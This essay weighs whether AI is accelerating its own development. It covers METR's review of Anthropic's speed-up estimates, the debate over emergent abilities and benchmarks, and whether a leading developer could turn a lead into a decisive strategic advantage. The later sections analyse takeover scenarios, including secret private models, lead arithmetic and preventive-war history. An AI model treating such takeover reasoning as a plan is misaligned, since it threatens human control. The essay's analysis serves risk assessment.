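Anthropic's statements about the pace changed considerably within three months. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than a doubling of the pace. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate of slightly less than a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

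The figure of two matters because Anthropic has committed to treating dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models carried little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

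In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. A few days before METR published, Anthropic warned investors in an amended IPO filing that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met it.

These statements could all be true, since progress could have sped up between August and November, the later estimates could include newer models, and 1.97 is less than two. But a reader who relied on the public report in August would have been more reassured than the company's private analysis justified. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before it could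 do all of the research itself.

Outsiders had underestimated the pace too. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 a few months later. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. When several informed forecasts miss in the same direction, later forecasts should have wider error margins, especially for faster progress.

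### Whether money explains the acceleration

Some critics doubted that AI's help was the main reason Anthropic's capabilities were growing. Ball cites two who posted in a personal capacity, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Between them, the critics complained that the redacted report lacked rigour and that the growth seemed to come from Anthropic's spending on computing power, which was growing even faster.

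METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this. Ball points out that Anthropic also uses computers to run its AI agents, which write code, design experiments and produce training data, and that every leading developer has enormously expanded this use since METR's baseline period. In the equation, a company can raise *R* by improving *A* or by renting more machines for the *A* it has. Only the first is a case of software feeding its own growth. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents because it has ten times the budget, that part of the acceleration will end when the budget stops growing.

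The distinction is hard to draw in practice because better AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on more computers. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on customers, investors and chip factories. Railways grew in much the same way, with revenue from existing lines paying for new track. Such a loop can grow very fast for several years, and outsiders can see it and interrupt it at many points. Ball thinks this is a good description of what is happening with AI, which contributes to its own improvement within the limits of the capital its builders can raise.

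Telling the two apart would take an experiment or a very detailed record. A company could hold its spending on agents constant for some months and see whether progress kept accelerating. METR had data on what Anthropic spends on agents, but nobody else can make the comparison from public evidence. In a July 2026 note listed by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined theoretically whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but nobody has measured this yet.

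### Patel on what AI research can check

Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and he bases this less on the current pace of progress than on the nature of AI research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on 24 November, begins with a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot edit his videos, and he had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job holds it back.

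He claims that AI research resembles mathematics more than video editing, because researchers can check so much of it automatically. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving AI while remaining mediocre elsewhere. He imagines an AI with this narrow skill compressing all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year and producing a system with general abilities. If so, the slow spread of AI through ordinary jobs is weak evidence about whether an explosion is near.

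The researcher Cindy Wu objected that he had skipped the hard part. Before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI can't cheat on, and gather the data and tasks to go with it. She considers this most of the work of building general AI.

Patel replied with examples of scores, the most basic being how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which developers already use to guide the first phase of training. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods invented for one narrow task have often turned out to work more generally. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming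 problems.

On data, Patel described a study that he had paid for and the Princeton student Jerry Han had carried out. It compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first phase of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and computer-generated text. Machine-learning researchers did that work without being experts in any other field, so Patel sees no reason an AI with the same skills could not do it.

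This is a good answer to the claim that progress depends on human experts supplying ever more knowledge, but it answers Wu less completely. The study covered public data for the first phase of training, while her objection applies most strongly to the later phase, in which an AI practises tasks and somebody must write the tasks and the grading. The transformer is also an example chosen in hindsight. Many tricks that raised a score in one setting did nothing in another, and researchers learned which ones still worked by trying them on larger systems.

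Checking a result can also take a lot of computing. Anyone can measure how well a new model predicts unseen text, but only after training it, and a full-scale test can occupy a large share of a company's computers for months. If Patel is right, strong recursion doesn't require human taste at every step, but it still requires as much computing as before. An AI company could in principle prove him right by showing that an AI had, several times in a row, chosen a research direction by itself, tested it on a fixed budget and produced a better successor, with the improvement growing each time.

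## Whether AI capabilities have grown in jumps so far

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes largely from test scores. A score can jump even when the underlying ability improves steadily, so judging whether capabilities have jumped requires knowing what earns points on the test.

### The same progress on two scales

Suppose an AI has to get all 50 steps of a task right. If it performs each step correctly 90% of the time, it completes 0.9^50, or 0.5%, of such tasks. At 99% per step, it completes 60.5%. A rise of nine percentage points in accuracy per step can therefore look like a jump when measured by finished tasks, because the system goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

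The effect appears even if errors fall at a perfectly regular rate, halving every year:

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 73% |

*Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models still lack, notes that when any score behaves like *x*^*n*, testing only a few models can make an ability seem to appear from nowhere.

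Both measurements are correct. A company that needs the whole task done gains something it did not have before. But someone who had followed the error rate could have predicted the gain, much as someone who had followed the development of rockets could have predicted the missile that crossed the Atlantic.

The example assumes that each step fails at random and at the same rate in every task, which is too simple. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so if every run were a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded every time on only about one task in 64. Some of the tasks may just have harder steps, but others may require an ability that GPT-5 lacked altogether.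 Gaining that ability could cause a jump that could not have been predicted from its error rate on easier tasks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden gains in language models since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, safety tests on today's models might give no warning about the next ones.

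In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by the scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the jumps appeared on measures such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right scores the same as one that gets none. When they used measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to each piece of the correct answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

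Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a smooth measure can be the misleading one. One measure they criticized was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. If the right answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly across the options, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25%, whatever the question, scores 0.75. Its error is half as large, although neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer.

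Du and colleagues compared a model's abilities with its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rather than with its size. They found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that continuous measures "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". The same review quotes other researchers who think these abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, and so are not truly emergent.

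Later work suggests that chance plays a part in apparent jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some runs learning the skill and others failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If one run in ten succeeds at one size, half at the next and nine in ten at the one after that, a researcher who trains a single model of each size will probably see a sudden breakthrough, though the average over many runs would show none. The two groups remained even when Zhao and colleagues used continuous measures, so the scoring method does not fully explain the apparent jumps.

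*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied the training of small models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random starts for each size. Skills appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task. This is direct evidence that a small internal change can have a sudden effect. But these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a large model that learns thousands of such patterns at different moments could still improve smoothly overall.

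Schaeffer and his colleagues explained many of the reported jumps, but not all. Their explanation is also less reassuring in practice than it seems. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it cannot average over many runs, and the public gets whichever outcome that run produced.

### Why an index looks smoother than its tests

Averaging over many skills, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, removes much of this noise. This is the public index that Anthropic adapted to track its own models. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it borrows a method from education that compares students who sat different exams. In a basic version of this method, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on a test of difficulty *D* of

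1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The curve is S-shaped. Suppose a model's capability goes from six points below a test's difficulty to six points above it. If *s* is 0.5, the score climbs from about 5% to 95%. If *s* is 0.1, it climbs only from 35% to 65%.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, a 12-point gain takes about ten months, so scores on a steep test can go from near zero to nearly full marks within a year while general capability stays on trend.

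Progress on the index has clearly sped up once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI. It warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. The best candidate for a jump came around the same time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in June 2024, at 130, and o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later. Models that do not reason at length had been improving by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini was roughly ten months ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method. If o1-mini is given its lowest plausible score, it was about three months ahead.

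Since then the index has risen at a fairly steady rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The website Globaia gives a later record of 174, but it also puts GPT-4 at 122, where Epoch AI's earlier table had 126. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical model in November 2026, so the difference between 167 and 174 could reflect the revision rather than progress.

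Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more carefully for a change in the rate of progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures (ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models.

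The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, whereas the other measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

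Equal gains on the index may not be equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100. If the statistical model stretched the upper part of the scale, steady progress would look like acceleration. This objection is weaker against the change in 2024, because METR measures task difficulty in hours of human work, and growth in its time horizons also sped up that year, by about 40% according to Epoch AI.

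Revising an index can make a jump appear between two existing models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that GPT-6 Astra, when it came out, performed much like its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead on a revised version of the index that used a different mix of tests.

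### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

The sharpest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.50% when it released the puzzles in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Those scores look less abrupt when the S-curve is taken into account. If the score were a simple success rate, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) would have grown about 86-fold in the first four months and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, or roughly threefold a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and the first was so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly alter the 86-fold figure. ARC Prize originally gave the best score at release as 0.37%, which would make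 the rise 116-fold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9% on the same test. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize got 62.7% with the standard harness it uses to compare all models, while the 99.9% comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI's launch chart set the higher score beside those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It adds that ARC Prize still saw a real step change in interactive reasoning, though not proof of general intelligence.

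The harness, meaning the software around a model, matters to users because they work with the two together. If a better harness raises a model's score from 63% to almost 100%, people can suddenly do more with it. But that gain comes from the harness, so a chart of models should not count it as a leap in the model's own ability.

### The best case for a jump in mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a test that Epoch AI built with mathematicians. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. GPT-5.5, released that April, reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June. The newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

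Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the correction probably helped strong models more than weak ones. It cannot account for most of the rise, because GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had already scored far above earlier results. With 43 problems, the gap between those two models is about six problems.

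Comparing only Anthropic's models also exaggerates the change, because Opus 4.5 was not the leading model when it appeared in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored three ECI points higher a few days before. Even so, going from solving roughly one problem in ten to three in four within months is very fast for questions meant to stay too hard for AI for years.

People who see a real jump here can point to more than one test. OpenAI says Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays Anthropic's claim that its November model solved two in theoretical physics. Open problems have no answer key, so these results depend less on test design. But one false step ruins a proof, much as it does the 50-step task, so a steady fall in errors could produce almost no publishable proofs for years and then a great many.

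Mathematics is therefore the strongest example of an abrupt change in what AI can do, but it is weaker evidence that the pace of improvement changed abruptly. In Epoch AI's April analysis, the index of mathematics tests began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, well before the Tier 4 scores rose sharply. Anyone who had noticed that acceleration would have expected AI to solve hard problems sooner, though perhaps not within a few months.

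Other skills have jumped between one release and the next. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests how well an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. On a programming test, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% with the same upgrade. Mowshowitz thought that Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, for most everyday purposes. A system can therefore jump at one skill while hardly changing at most others, but the runaway scenario requires broader improvement.

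### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

METR's time horizon for an AI is the length of task that METR predicts the AI will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model had reached the limit of what the test could reliably measure. METR had already called its expanded task set "nearly saturated" in a February progress report.

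The chart caused alarm. That month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover software, not general intelligence. He cited a graph by Ramez Naam on which Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on ECI, a broader measure. He also credited much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters. Adding a tool can raise scores once without raising them again the next year.

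Marcus's point about reliability is more about how good Mythos was than about whether it was a jump. He notes that METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level, and METR expects the true trend at still higher reliability to be similar. METR does not measure 99% reliability because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

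Anthropic's own data were less reassuring. On its adapted version of ECI, Mythos Preview scored above the trend line for earlier models, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend in the line. The width of that range shows that a few new models are weak evidence about the trend. Anthropic's version also relies mostly on its private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

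Later scores on the public index, ECI, supported Marcus on this point. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June alongside Mythos 5, scored 162.5. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached 161.7 by then, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored exactly that seven weeks earlier. This is evidence against a large jump in general ability in the spring of 2026, but a broad average could hide a jump in software or hacking. METR's later estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace also used models that the public index did not include.

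The two charts also look different because of their units. Epoch AI says that when it launched ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. A steady gain of 14 points a year would therefore double horizons about every four months, so the same progress appears as a straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on METR's.

METR's unit is not uniform either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. A model that improved steadily would seem to jump as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. The measured horizon also depends on the set of tasks. The same GPT-5 model had a horizon of 2 hours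 17 minutes on METR's original set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the set that METR (2026) introduced in January.

In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded by November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Evidence is therefore lacking where it would be most valuable. The old tasks could not have shown a jump in a model's horizon from 20 hours to 200.

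Evidence from ordinary work points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI to measure how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, a concern METR had also raised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of ECI.

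Neither finding rules out a later jump. Naam's comparison covers only four months at one company. Hong's standard has a threshold, so a model could get much closer to it without passing, just as an AI that cuts its error rate per step from 10% to 5% still fails nearly all 50-step tasks. For the same reason, if models suddenly began to pass, that alone would not show that progress had sped up.

### What a break in trend would look like

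A real break in the trend would appear on a fixed set of problems, run with one harness, where the old models scored well above zero and the new ones well below full marks. It would also appear on several kinds of test, including some that developers had not trained for. WeirdML is useful here because its trend did not bend in 2024, when the trends on the other tests did.

If AI progress sped up, people might need months to recognise it. If the pace on ECI doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best model after three months would be only 3.5 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points either side of its score, so one such model would be barely distinguishable from a lucky result. Several models in a row above the trend would be much stronger evidence, but by then half a year might have passed. A single leap of 14 points, equal to a year's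 progress, would be obvious immediately. Epoch AI also warns that its method for finding accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might build up gradually.

The smooth growth so far is a reasonable guide to the next few months, and forecasters who extended the line on ECI have done well since late 2024. Past growth is a much poorer guide to the whole period before superhuman AI, because the record covers only about four years and already contains one bend that there was no reason to expect from the earlier trend. In Epoch AI's analysis, several upward-bending curves did about as well on individual measures as the pair of straight lines. Such curves are close together over the years already measured but diverge later.

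The same problem affects forecasts of a slowdown. Marcus compares people who extend METR's curve indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects the doubling to continue until college. He is right that the doubling must stop, but METR's curve does not show when. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

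AI capabilities have grown smoothly because people directed the research, with budgets and computing power that grew every year. Growth could level off if money or chips ran short, and it could speed up if AI took over the research. The past record is not enough to predict by how much, because it was made under the old conditions.

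## Whether a lead in AI would become power over everyone else

Even if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading developer would gain control over everyone else only if it turned its lead into power before rivals caught up or stopped it. It would then have the decisive strategic advantage described in the runaway story's third premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination, as Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the book. A developer with that advantage might choose not to use it.

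To gain such an advantage, a developer has to get ahead and stay ahead, either by keeping its methods secret or by moving too fast for anyone to copy them. It also has to convert better AI into money, weapons or political control, and its rivals must neither catch up, nor combine against it, nor attack it. Bostrom found that leading projects in the past were often a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals, and thought such a lead could be enough if takeoff was fast.

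Grace added that AI could become far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone this advantage. If thousands of customers each controlled their own copies, the copies would serve thousands of different purposes.

### The arithmetic of leads

Suppose two developers follow the same curve, with one *L* months ahead. If AI doubles in quality every *d* months, the leader's AI is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as good as the other's.

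| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| One year | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

This multiple stays the same if the doubling time is constant, but it grows if the doublings get shorter. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the last. The leader completes ten doublings in about 40 months, by which time a rival six months behind has completed five. The leader's AI is then 32 times as good, although the lead is still six months. This is why Bostrom thought that a project starting just behind the leader might be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence.

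How much power a leader gets from better software also depends on how many computers each side has. Suppose the leader's software is 64 times better than everyone else's. With 1% of the world's AI computers, the leader would do about 39% of the world's AI work, less than the others combined. With 10% of the computers, it would do about seven times as much as the others combined.

In a reply that Grace published with her notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, so the team would need a lead of about 13 years if AI doubled its productivity every year, or 13 months if it doubled every month. A commenter objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could overpower a few armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought a rich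 company was more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with large-scale theft.

The formula also leaves out imitation, theft and bottlenecks. Rivals can study the leader's products, hire its staff or steal its code. If progress stalls because everyone needs more chips or slow experiments, the leader stalls first, and a rival six months behind on the same curve catches up six months later, however large the multiple had become.

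### Kokotajlo's case for an advantage without a jump

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might gain a decisive advantage even if AI advanced quickly everywhere at once. He assumed Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world.

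He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. By 1860, for instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

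The leader could use all public research and add its own secret discoveries, so it would not have to out-invent everyone else combined. Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, because spying still depends on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but still needed four more years to make its own.

In his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the later example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but he estimates that its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. However, the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops, while a developer with 30 years' worth of new designs would still have to make them. *Evaluating Decisive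 Strategic Advantage* notes critics' point that a new weapon may need scarce materials and slow physical tests, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may fail when soldiers first use it.

Kokotajlo himself found a different fault in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival's progress then speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas give the leader less than four months' lead. Even if the leader doubled its secret ideas to 600, it would be only about seven months ahead.

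The table has the same problem. A six-month lead with yearly doubling makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If both developers speed up to monthly doubling and the multiple stays at 1.4, the lead shrinks to about two weeks. The multiple reaches 64 only if the leader stays six months ahead throughout the speed-up. That is plausible only if each developer's progress comes mainly from its own secret work, because developers speed up together when most progress is public.

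Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company making 30% of the strategically important progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company could take control of a government instead of fighting it, for example by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

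They also disagreed about secrecy. Christiano, like Grace, expected a small group to sell or lease its technology instead of hoarding it. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had gone for years without a profit, supported by its parent company. Investors can fund a secretive project for a while, but if rivals' revenue is growing tenfold a year, even a generous initial budget may soon be small by comparison.

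In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Spreading power makes a single winner less likely, but each extra project might lose control of its AI. The plan therefore relies on its slower pace and greater openness to limit that risk.

### How far apart developers have been

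So far, the lead in AI has changed often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had led for much more than three months.

These figures are for models rather than companies, and a company can overtake its own leading model with a new one. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, in April 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, far inside the margin of error. OpenAI therefore led for only a little longer than either of its models did.

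Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

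A lag in months can make a gap look smaller than it is. The lag is counted from when a closed model first reached the same score, so it stays short even if the best closed models have improved unusually fast since then. Epoch AI put the four-month lag of May 2026 at eight points on its index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year.

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a seven-month lead lets the leader's AI handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. That is valuable to a business or an army, but it would not let anyone rule the world. If the length doubled every month, the same lead would let the leader's AI handle tasks 128 times as long. The small leads so far are therefore reassuring only if progress does not speed up greatly, or if leads shrink when it does.

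### Models the public has not seen

Public rankings mostly compare models that companies have released, and a developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Suppose the leader uses each model privately for six months before releasing it, while its rival waits two. If the rival releases an equally capable model two months after the leader does, it looks two months behind but is actually six months behind. If both wait equally long, the public gap is accurate.

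Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of a model that some people could use long before others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used it to find and fix software flaws before its public release. In June 2026, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests the model helped, though other AI tools were improving too.

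A private model like this could give its owner a large temporary advantage, since it could find flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic shared the model with other organisations, and each flaw they fixed was one fewer for an attacker to use. A government or company seeking domination would keep both the model and the flaws secret. It would give up revenue and outside feedback, but rivals would have no product to copy. It could also use the private model to build the next one. Public data cannot show how large such a gap has become, so the frequent changes at the top of the index don't put a firm limit on its size.

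### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. These weapons were enormously more powerful than earlier explosives, but they did not give the United States control of the world. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One explanation is that the Americans had too few bombs. Declassified US figures put the stockpile at two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Aircraft also had to carry them past Soviet defences. One commenter on Grace's notes argued that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to an attack by overrunning the rest of Europe. On this explanation, the United States needed about four years after inventing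 the bomb to build a large arsenal, and by then its monopoly had ended.

Other explanations involve restraint. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's account, says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann supported preventive war at times. It says the reasons for holding back include moral cost, public opinion and fear of losing what one already has. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports that President Eisenhower later rejected such a war because of the expected deaths.

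Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union in 1947 and won automatically. That is doubtful, because the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the time. By the early 1950s it had hundreds, and the Soviet Union still had few ways to strike American cities, so restraint explains more of why the United States did not attack then.

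If the United States did not act because it lacked the means, a leader in AI would need a larger advantage or a faster way to use it. If the Americans lacked the will, a more ruthless government might still act. An ordinary government might also act if it could win without killing millions, and Alexander suggests that superintelligence might make a bloodless change of regime possible.

The case is weaker evidence about small groups. The United States already had the world's largest economy, and Grace pointed out that any small group that helped make the bomb would have found it hard to dominate the world by itself.

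### How rivals might respond

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to act before a leader can win. They distinguish between weapons that would let a state subdue others but leave their nuclear deterrent intact, and a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel that deterrent. A strategic monopoly would be extraordinarily hard to achieve. If a rival could launch 500 warheads and a defence stopped 99% of them, five would still get through.

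Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even attempting such a monopoly threatens other states, so rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to one, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by damaging its data centres. They think the threat of sabotage already deters countries from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

Their historical examples are less conclusive. Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened, and both countries built the bomb. Leaders consider preventive action but may not dare to take it. They would also have to notice the AI project in time. If a secret model went from slightly ahead to far ahead within a few months, rivals might still be arguing about the evidence after their chance to stop it had passed.

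### Why the first inventor may not gain most

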